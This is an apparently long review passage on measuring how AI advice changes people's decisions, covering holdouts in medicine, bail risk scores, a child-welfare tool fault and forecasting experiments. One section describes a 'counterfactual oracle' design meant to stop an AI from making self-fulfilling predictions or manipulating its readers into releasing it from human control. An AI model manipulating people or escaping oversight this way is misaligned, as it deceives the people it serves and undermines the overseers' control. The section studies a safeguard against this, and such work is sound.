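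Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare ways of updating a score over many years, measuring the harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score. If developers never update the score, or refit it on everyone, its error persists and adds some harm for each patient, so the total grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a holdout, and with updates that become more frequent as the population grows, the total can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). A population 1,000 times as large then has about 100 times the total harm, and the harm per person falls to a tenth. These results apply to large populations and depend on simplifying assumptions, including that risks drift gradually and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error.

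The main example is ASPRE, a pre-eclampsia score that doctors can use early in pregnancy to decide who should take aspirin. The example assumes a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per version. Doctors give aspirin to the 10 per cent of women with the highest scores. One method of calculation gives a best holdout of 10,271 women and another gives 13,313, both about 3 per cent of the pregnancies. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years is almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. Holding out far too few women would be worse than holding out somewhat too many, because a poor score affects everyone who receives it.

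The original patient data weren't public, so the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score would improve. The example shows how to do the calculation, but a health service would need its own figures. The right number of cases in which to withhold the advice also depends on the purpose. Measuring an agreement rate takes about 900 cases, but refitting this score takes over 10,000, partly because refitting relies on data from women who develop pre-eclampsia, and only about 2.4 per cent would.

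### How often people see the advice

So far we have assumed that a person's response to advice on one case doesn't depend on how many other cases came with advice. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this assumption. The Wisconsin judge saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might largely ignore a tool that is missing half the time, but rely on it if it were always available.

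A simple version of their model makes the switch rate rise with the share of cases in which the person has seen advice. Suppose blind agreement is 70 per cent, and the switch rate is 10 per cent plus a fifth of that share:

| Share of cases with advice | Switch rate | Agreement when advice is shown | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 20% | 76% | 6 points |
| **95%** | 29% | 78.7% | 8.7 points |
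| **100%** | 30% | 79% | 9 points |

An experiment that shows advice in half of the cases would underestimate the effect of advice in full use by a third. Withholding advice in only 5 per cent of cases would give an estimate very close to the full-use effect, which is a good reason to keep holdouts small.

An experiment that shows judges only half of the advice could also overstate how much they would respond to it in full use. Raji and Liu describe a judge with limited capacity, who pays less attention as the number of "high risk" warnings grows, and a judge who loses trust after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Both would respond less if they saw all of the advice.

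When Raji and Liu ran simulations with the Wisconsin data, changing how cases were assigned to simulated judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. They chose the rules for how the simulated judges responded, so the results show how large the distortion could be if real judges behave this way, but not whether they do.

The Wisconsin researchers tested whether advice in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test couldn't have detected the problem, because it reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the overall share with advice at one half. They are right about the test, but whether the problem exists remains an open question.

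An experiment could test whether the share of cases with advice affects the switch rate by randomly assigning several judges to see advice in, say, 20, 50 or 90 per cent of cases. If the switch rate is the same in all three groups, the share doesn't matter. Raji and Liu call for more experiments that randomise judges as well as cases. Their simplest design gives one judge advice in every case and another judge none, but real judges differ in many ways, so a reliable comparison would need many judges.

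### People who have become used to the AI

Like a silent trial, a holdout can't undo what staff have already learned from using the AI. If they now reach its answer without seeing it in a tenth of the cases where they would once have disagreed, a blind agreement rate of 70 per cent rises to 73, and the holdout underestimates the AI's influence by 3 percentage points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues raise the same concern about risk scores and suggest having separate staff handle the held-out cases.

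Staff may also have lost some skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the system switched on or off automatically by date, so the days without AI were in effect a holdout.

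The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

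If this was a real loss of skill, the holdout would make the AI's benefit look larger than it is relative to the time before the AI arrived. Suppose the doctors found adenomas in 30 per cent of patients with the AI on. The AI would seem to add 7.6 percentage points compared with the days when it was off, but only 1.6 compared with the time before it arrived. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori make a similar point in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They say that doctors in the control groups of randomised trials may have lost skill too, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit.

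The evidence for a loss of skill is not strong, though. The clinics randomised which days had AI but not when it was introduced, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for 37 per cent of patients. Sánchez adds that three months is a short period and that the season could have contributed. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination didn't change.

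Van de Sande and colleagues accept the finding but interpret it differently. They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as inspecting the whole bowel surface. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Unaided performance changes under either interpretation, so the choice between them makes little difference when interpreting a holdout.

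A later trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres 28.3 per cent of the time before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent of the time after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

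The two results don't necessarily conflict. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Doctors might lose some skill while they use AI regularly and regain it once they stop. A holdout in a working hospital is like the Polish situation, so the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

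The holdout is still the right way to measure how the hospital's present staff would decide if the AI failed tomorrow. To learn how often doctors with no exposure to the AI would agree with it, the hospital needs decisions from before the AI arrived or from doctors who have never used it. A hospital that ran a silent trial first can compare the two rates. If staff agreed with the AI in 70 per cent of cases in the silent trial and in 76 per cent of held-out cases a year later, with the same AI and similar patients, they have probably learned to decide more like the AI.

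A hospital group could instead introduce the AI at different clinics on randomly chosen dates. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of this kind, in which Welsh general practices received a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission. Clinics that are still waiting for the AI provide decisions from staff who aren't yet used to it, but this comparison ends once every clinic has the AI.

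Randomising whole clinics makes the estimate less precise, because decisions within a clinic tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between decisions in the same clinic, 900 cases from nine clinics give only as much information as about 150 independent ones. The margin of error for a 70 per cent agreement rate then grows from 3 percentage points to about 7.

### Is it right to withhold useful advice?

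In a holdout, some patients go without advice that might help them so that others can benefit from better evidence. Patients expect doctors to use all the information available, and most would be surprised to learn that a computer had hidden some of it at random. Chislett and colleagues examine this conflict in holdouts that developers use to refit risk scores. They note that such a holdout may breach a doctor's duty to the individual patient and, if nobody tells the patient, the duty to be truthful.

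They defend holdouts by arguing that the alternatives also cause harm. Without a holdout, developers must either keep a score that is growing less accurate or refit it on contaminated outcomes, and both can mislead the doctors of every future patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that not using a holdout is often unethical. But they accept that developers must use a less accurate score where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

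Asking for consent doesn't easily resolve the conflict. People who volunteer to go without the score probably differ from those who don't, so a score fitted to volunteers may work badly for others. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or regions would give neighbours the same care, but care would then depend on where patients live, creating a "postcode lottery". Chislett and colleagues conclude that a random holdout without consent can be defensible if the predicted event poses no immediate serious danger and the patients aren't especially vulnerable, though they warn that it could still damage trust in the health system.

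Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout acceptable for some scores but not others. They expect little immediate harm from withholding SPARRA, which estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year and which family doctors use as one consideration among many. But they call a holdout for Epic's sepsis model "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", because sepsis can kill within hours and the patients are often too ill to consent.

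Clinical trials usually rest on *equipoise*, real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues doubt that it applies to a score already in use. They argue that if the score has been shown to help, there is no uncertainty, and if it hasn't, there is no reason to use it. This is a strong objection to withholding a proven score for years, but a much weaker one when a hospital's main evidence for its AI is how often people who saw the advice agreed with it, because then nobody knows whether the advice helps. The Wisconsin judge made no more mistakes without the recommendation than with it, so the people whose recommendations stayed hidden don't appear to have been worse off.

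Withholding the AI was harder to justify in the Polish clinics, because randomised trials had found that AI raises the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points, although many observational studies found no benefit. An ethics committee nevertheless waived consent, partly because the device was already approved and examinations both with and without AI were part of routine care. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that switching an AI off from time to time also gives doctors practice in working without it. A small holdout could provide that practice as well as data on decisions made without the AI.

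A hospital can estimate in advance how many extra mistakes a holdout might cause. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, advice raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on average. If advice helped as much in the hospital, withholding it in 900 cases would lead to about 40 extra mistakes. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are small and easy to correct, but not if some of them are missed cancers.

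To measure agreement, a hospital only has to withhold the advice until staff have given a first answer. It can do this in a random 5 per cent of cases and reveal the recommendation before anyone acts. Staff would answer twice only in those cases, though they may still stick too firmly to their first answer, as the veterinary radiologists did. Refitting a risk score requires more, because the patient's outcome must also be free of the score's influence. Where even a short delay could be dangerous, evaluators have to estimate what staff would have decided without advice from cases in which everyone saw it.

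## Can the unadvised decision be estimated when everyone saw the advice?

Suppose a hospital has shown doctors its AI's advice on every case for two years. To calculate its blind agreement rate, it would need to know what each doctor would have decided without the advice. The hospital can't observe this *counterfactual* decision in any single case, because the doctor decided only once, after seeing the recommendation. Asking the doctor afterwards doesn't help much, since many of the physicians who switched in Ryan and colleagues' experiment did not say that the AI had changed their decision.

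Estimating an average over many cases is more realistic. For such a *counterfactual estimate*, the hospital needs decisions that people made without the advice, or with different advice, and a reason to think that those people and cases resemble its own. In a holdout, the reason is that the cases were chosen at random. Otherwise evaluators have to assume the resemblance, and the estimate can be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

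### Decisions from before the AI arrived

The easiest method is to run the AI on cases from before it was introduced and count how often its answers match the old decisions. This assumes that nothing else affecting agreement changed at the same time. Suppose an AI that advises doctors matches 70 per cent of their old decisions and 84 per cent of their current ones. If new treatment guidelines would have brought the doctors 5 points closer to the AI anyway, the advice accounts for only 9 of the 14 points. The AI also must not have been trained on the old decisions, or it will match them more often than it would match new decisions made without its advice.

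Comparing decisions made shortly before and after a tool is adopted leaves less time for other things to change. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compares defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a risk score. More defendants were released without a financial bond once the score was in use. But a comparison over such a short period captures only people's first reactions to a tool.

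Another safeguard is a comparison group that the advice didn't reach. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began to recommend release without cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) before the law. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they show what might have happened without one. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that release without cash bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. Judges' agreement with the recommendation therefore rose to about 46 per cent, which implies a switch rate of 22 per cent if no judge moved away from it.

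This method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the recommendation. The same law required police to stop making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases, so most of the rise is due to the recommendation. Because judges were already using the risk level, the 31 per cent isn't a fully unadvised rate.

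A hospital could compare its doctors' decisions with those at a neighbouring hospital that doesn't have the AI. It would have to assume that the two hospitals' doctors and patients are alike, or at least changing in the same way, which is doubtful if the more ambitious hospitals buy AI first.

### Advice that changes at a cut-off

Many systems use a cut-off to turn a score into a recommendation. Cases just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but come with different advice, as with the red triangles on the dog x-rays. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, a jump in people's decisions there measures the effect of the advice.

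In Kentucky, the risk label changed at the same cut-off as the recommendation. A defendant with 13 risk points was labelled moderate-risk and got the recommendation, while one with 14 was labelled high-risk and didn't. After the law took effect in June 2011, judges released defendants just below the cut-off without cash bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, when neither group had a recommendation. Judges were probably reacting to the words "moderate" and "high", and defendants with 14 points were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Albright therefore attributes only the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation. An evaluator who had data only from after the law took effect would have estimated an effect about twice as large.

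A cut-off also provides no evidence about cases far from it, where people may be surer of their own view. And the estimate may depend on where the cut-off is set. In Raji and Liu's simulations, moving the cut-off changed the measured effect of the advice on judges' decisions, because a lower cut-off produced more warnings.

### Reweighting by the chance of seeing the advice

Sometimes staff choose whether to look at the advice. Suppose a clinic has 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and doctors open the AI's advice in 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones. Working alone, they would match the AI in 90 per cent of easy cases and 50 per cent of hard ones, so true blind agreement is 70 per cent. But the cases where they left the advice unopened are mostly easy, so the match rate among them is 82 per cent.

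*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects this by giving each unadvised case the weight

weight = 1 / (chance that such a case goes without advice)

Each easy case counts 1.25 times (1/0.8) and each hard case 5 times (1/0.2). The 80 easy and 20 hard cases then stand for 100 of each, and the weighted match rate is 70 per cent.

Reweighting needs two assumptions. *Conditional exchangeability* means that the records capture everything that affects both whether a doctor opens the advice and what the doctor decides. If doctors open it when they feel unsure, and nobody records that feeling, the estimate will probably be too high. *Positivity* means that every kind of case sometimes goes without advice. If the hospital showed the advice every time, there are no unadvised cases to reweight, so the method can only work when some decisions were made without the advice.

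### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Accidents sometimes produce cases decided without the AI's advice. If a server failure hides the advice for a day, that day's cases work like a holdout, as long as the failure had nothing to do with the cases. A crash caused by heavy load doesn't meet this condition, because it happens on the busiest days.

The best-studied accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using public records on the family. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly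 returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high, though usually not by much.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score that the tool should have displayed for each report. Workers investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but the kinds of report they investigated changed. Among reports that deserved a mandatory mark, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. If no worker moved away from the tool's view, about 31 per cent of the decisions that would have gone against the tool switched to agree with it.

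Then they looked at the faulty scores. If workers had followed the display blindly, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever the correct score was. They didn't:

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| **A score of 11–15 that was too low** | almost 60% |
| **A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high** | about 30% |
| **A mandatory mark (all reports)** | 66% |
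| **A mandatory mark that should not have been there** | 57% |

Workers seem to have had good reasons for departing from the low scores. Among the reports they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

So the workers partly deferred to the tool. It changed which families they investigated, but they also noticed many reports that it had underrated. They did better than the radiologists who followed planted errors on mammograms, partly because they had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had often learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might not do as well. The tool also showed only a score, without reasons. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers not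 to open the records.

The same team reanalysed the data in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). To check the before-and-after comparison, they split the period before the tool into two parts and found similar investigation rates in both, so the later shift probably wasn't part of an existing trend. They also ruled out a cut-off analysis, because the tool's inputs are mostly counts and yes-or-no facts, and reports just above and below a cut-off can differ in important ways.

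The reanalysis also shows why the accident can prove little. The errors weren't random, since the researchers could partly predict their size from other facts about the family, and reports with scores that were too low may have been more serious. The data can therefore rule out blind obedience, but they can't establish how often workers switched. Workers also saw wrong scores rather than no scores, and a worker who ignores a wrong score may still have been influenced by the tool. Workers investigated more of the riskiest reports even when the fault had removed the mandatory mark. Many of those reports still had high scores, but the researchers suggest that workers may also have learned from the tool to pay more attention to a family's history.

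One result suggested automation bias. Workers had about 2.4 times the odds of investigating when a mandatory mark appeared by mistake, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. Only 41 reports had such a mark, and the result missed the study's strict significance threshold (p = 0.02, against a limit of 0.01). Automation bias is still plausible because asking a supervisor takes effort, and extra work also made people reject fewer suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

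An average switch rate can also hide large differences in how often people switch at different scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but took extreme ones into account.

### Changing the advice on purpose

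It would be unethical to deliberately show child-welfare workers wrong scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used an acceptable alternative at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission that were about equally accurate but gave over 70 per cent of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random, so no applicant was assigned a model known to be worse.

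Seeing the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the scores only as a rough guide to where attention was needed. A hospital that must always show some advice could copy this design. It would learn whether doctors' decisions depend on which recommendation they see, but not what they would decide without one.

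### Noticing when a model has stopped working

A high agreement rate gives little warning that an AI is failing, because doctors who trust it will keep agreeing with it. Patients' outcomes are a better guide, but doctors change them when they act on a prediction, so evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the extra treatment.

One answer is to monitor the model only on untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when this works. The model rated most untreated patients as low-risk, so its overall error rate among them can mislead. Evaluators should instead track its errors over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They must also assume either that doctors' choice of whom to treat, given the prediction, is unrelated to how patients would fare untreated, or that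 any bias from that choice stays constant.

Suppose 30 per cent of patients with a certain score would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat some of those most likely to fall ill, so only 25 per cent of the untreated patients do. If that 5-point gap stays the same and the figure for untreated patients later rises to 35 per cent, then 40 per cent of all patients with that score would now fall ill without treatment.

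When doctors trust a model too much, the patients who would reveal a problem can disappear from the data. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and nearly nobody below it. When the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, over-trust delayed the alarm substantially, because almost all of those patients were treated and so dropped out of the data. When it went wrong equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference, because enough affected patients remained untreated. Feng and colleagues suggest remedies that include withholding the model's recommendations for some patients at random, where that is ethical.

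*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of monitoring for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a prediction by booking an early follow-up visit.

| | Observational monitoring | Interventional monitoring |
|---|---|---|
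| **Who gets a follow-up visit** | Doctors choose after seeing the prediction | Chance decides, with known probabilities |
| **To estimate how often predictions are right** | Assumes exchangeability and positivity, and needs a preliminary period to learn doctors' habits | Needs only positivity, which the design can guarantee |
| **To test whether predictions are too extreme for some group** | Assumes exchangeability | Needs neither assumption |

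Nobody can check from observational data alone whether the records capture doctors' reasons. Positivity is also more likely to fail when the model is more accurate, because doctors then have better reason to follow it every time.

In the researchers' simulations, randomising the visits exposed a failing model sooner when the model deteriorated for patients with a follow-up visit. When it deteriorated for patients without one, ordinary practice already supplied more of the relevant data, and randomising slowed detection. A method that ignored doctors' reactions was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest.

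Neither kind of monitoring shows what doctors would have decided without the advice. Interventional monitoring randomises the treatment, which replaces the doctor's decision. To learn what doctors would decide unadvised, a hospital has to randomise whether they see the advice.

### Scoring an AI only on answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a way to remove the AI's incentive to influence people, rather than remove its influence from the data afterward. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. If it earns a reward when its predictions come true, it can earn that reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke also worry that a very capable oracle could manipulate its readers into releasing it from human control.

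Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer. With a small probability, a random event called an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone.
2. After an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

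The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the oracle's answer and F is the true value. S is a *proper scoring rule*, such as −(F − o)², which on average pays most when the oracle reports the value it really expects. Because only unread answers earn anything, the best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Persuading the reader earns nothing.

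Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's predictions. When people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. An oracle scored on predictions that people read would score best by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then be exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did.

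Developers could apply the same rule to a medical AI by training it only on held-out cases, where doctors decided without its advice. More persuasive wording would then not improve its training score. But its recommendations would still influence the doctors who read them, so the ordinary agreement rate would remain contaminated.

With this method, people never read the answers that are scored. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, the developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and nobody benefits from those 1,000. People can't get around this by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but the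 AI's predictions would depend on how well that model describes a world without the answers.

The design also suits only some questions. The automatic system must still find the right answer after an erasure, so asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone then tries the treatment anyway. The system must also resist tampering. The prediction describes a world in which nobody acted on it, which is ideal for warnings, because people want to keep them from coming true, but less useful for someone who needs to know what will happen once the prediction is announced.

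### When an estimate has to do

Random withholding is better evidence than any of these estimates, because nobody has to argue that the two groups of cases are alike. An accident comes closest if it is unrelated to the cases it affects, but few accidents are. A cut-off is convincing for cases near it, especially if older data show how large the jump there was before the advice existed. A before-and-after comparison covers more cases, but other changes can more easily distort it. Adding a group that never received the advice makes it much stronger. Reweighting is the least reliable method when staff choose whether to look at the advice, because their reasons for looking are often unrecorded.

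Evaluators still need these estimates when the decisions lie in the past, when the law requires staff to see the advice, or when withholding it could kill someone, as with advice about sepsis. Outsiders such as regulators may have only the records. Randomised evidence is also scarce in some fields. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) says that, as far as its authors know, the Wisconsin bail experiment was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges.

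In those situations, it helps to use two methods that would fail for different reasons, and to publish a range instead of a single figure. In the earlier example, where agreement rose from 70 to 84 per cent, an evaluator who thinks other changes added 0 to 5 points should report blind agreement of 70 to 75 per cent. If there are no older decisions, accidents, cut-offs or people without access, the evaluator can report only the wide range that follows from assuming an upper limit on the switch rate.

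## How does forecasting separate influence from accuracy?

Forecasting questions eventually get an answer. If a person and an AI both estimate the chance that a currency will pass a certain level by 1 June, researchers can measure how far the AI's forecast moved the person's. Once the outcome is known, they can separately check whether the move brought the person closer to it. With a treatment plan or a subjective label, they can often check the move only against another expert's opinion.

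A forecast of this kind also seldom changes the outcome, unlike a medical warning. For example, a volunteer's guess about an exchange rate doesn't move the rate.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

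Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. They see a model's forecast of 70 per cent and move halfway towards it, to 50 per cent. The bank then leaves rates unchanged.

| | Before seeing the model's forecast | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's forecast** | 30% | 50% |
| **Squared distance from the model's forecast** | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | 0.09 | 0.25 |

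The person now agrees with the model much more closely and is less accurate. Judging whether the move was wise takes many such questions, because unlikely things do happen. If events like this one happen 30 per cent of the time, staying at 30 gives an average score of 0.21 and moving to 50 gives 0.25, where lower is better. If they happen 60 per cent of the time, staying gives 0.33 and moving still gives 0.25, so the move was a good one.

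In general, if a person moves a fraction w of the way from their own forecast f to the model's forecast m (w is the weight of advice), then

new score = (1 − w) × person's old score + w × model's score − w(1 − w)(f − m)²

The last term is the improvement that comes from combining two different forecasts. Because of it, a person who moves partway towards an equally accurate model improves their score on average, and even a slightly worse model can help. If the forecasts are always 40 points apart and the person moves halfway, the model's average score can be up to 0.08 worse than the person's before the move makes the person's score worse. But the move shrinks the distance between person and model by the same proportion whether the model is excellent or useless, so we can't judge the model's quality from closeness alone.

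### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a competition to find out whether people forecast better with help from machines. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a platform called SAGE. Over eight months in 2019, 1,085 people recruited online forecast 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, flu cases and battle deaths.

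About half of the participants, the control group, used a separate platform with no charts or machine forecasts. SAGE randomly assigned the other 547 to three groups. The first saw charts of past data, the second also saw a machine forecast, and the third could also adjust the machine's settings. The forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends patterns in past data, and were available for 177 of the questions.

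The table gives Brier scores after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Zero is average, and lower is better.

| | Mean | Median | Score that the best quarter beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| **Charts** | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| **Charts and machine forecasts** | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| **Charts and adjustable machine forecasts** | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

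The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because SAGE assigned people to those two groups at random and both used the same platform. Seeing the machine's forecast barely changed the average score. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that it helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. People with adjustable forecasts rarely changed the settings.

In the competition's main result, SAGE's best method of combining everyone's forecasts scored 0.3065, about a tenth better than the 0.3398 scored by the best method that used the control group alone. (This version of the Brier score adds up the errors on every answer option and runs from 0 to 2, so lower is better.) The improvement can't all be credited to the machines, because SAGE's method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own and so had about twice as many people to draw on. About 66 per cent of the improvement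 came from adding SAGE's forecasters, about 31 per cent from a better way of combining the control group's forecasts, and only the remaining 3 per cent from feeding the machine forecasts directly into the combination.

Some of that middle share may be due to the machine forecasts that SAGE's users had seen. On questions with a good machine forecast, the combined answers of people who could see one scored 6 per cent better than those of people who couldn't, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

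### Who followed the machine, and when it helped

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, measured the influence itself, using SAGE data from a different set of people, who were unpaid volunteers. Nobody had recorded a forecast before seeing the machine's. The researchers therefore estimated what people would have forecast from a randomly assigned group that saw only the charts. Their model is

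forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

The average α was 0.86, so people moved about 14 per cent of the way to the machine's forecast, whereas the pathologists in the earlier experiment moved about halfway. As a rough check, if everyone moves 14 per cent of the way towards the same number, the variance of their forecasts should fall to 0.86², or 74 per cent of its old value. It fell from 0.073 to 0.052, which is 71 per cent of its old value.

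Skilled forecasters gave the machine forecasts more weight than unskilled ones did, about 15 per cent compared with 7 per cent in the researchers' basic model. But among the radiographers and pathologists discussed earlier, the less experienced followed the AI more. The results may differ because the studies measured skill differently. Abeliuk and colleagues sorted people by their accuracy on 126 other questions that had no machine forecasts, and years in a job are a much less reliable guide to accuracy.

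Skilled people were also better at choosing when to follow the machine. They gave it noticeably more weight on questions where it beat most human forecasters. This tendency was about a third as strong among less skilled people and could have been due to chance. Both groups followed the machine more readily when its forecast favored the same outcome as theirs with more confidence, and this effect was nearly twice as strong among the less skilled.

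The researchers then simulated how accuracy would change if people trusted the machine more or less. More trust helped when the machine was better than at least half of the human forecasters and hurt when it was worse, and the harm from bad forecasts was somewhat larger than the benefit from good ones. Following the machine because it confirmed one's own view reduced accuracy most when its forecasts were poor. In one question, people forecast the exchange rate of the South Korean won on 29 June 2018. As the date approached, people without the machine's forecast moved towards the right answer, while those who could see it stayed closer to it.

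An agreement score would count all of this movement alike. Abeliuk and colleagues can't fully explain it either, because α is near 1 both for a person who is very sure of their own view and for one who distrusts the machine.

### A good assistant and a bad one

Language models can discuss a question and also supply a number. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether the quality of such an assistant matters in *AI-augmented predictions*. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a share index, the dollar's price in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea.

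Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. For one group, the researchers told the model to follow the habits of *superforecasters*, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For the other, they told it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that was told not to forecast.

The answers were quantities and not probabilities, so the researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the true value instead of using Brier scores. They put the six questions on a common scale, on which lower numbers are better:

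| | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model that gave no forecasts** | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| **Overconfident assistant** | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| **Well-built assistant** | 0.68 | 0.40 |

In the planned analysis, both assistants helped, with no significant difference between them. But when the researchers asked each assistant directly, the well-built one was closer to the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 20 per cent, while the overconfident one overestimated it by 471 per cent.

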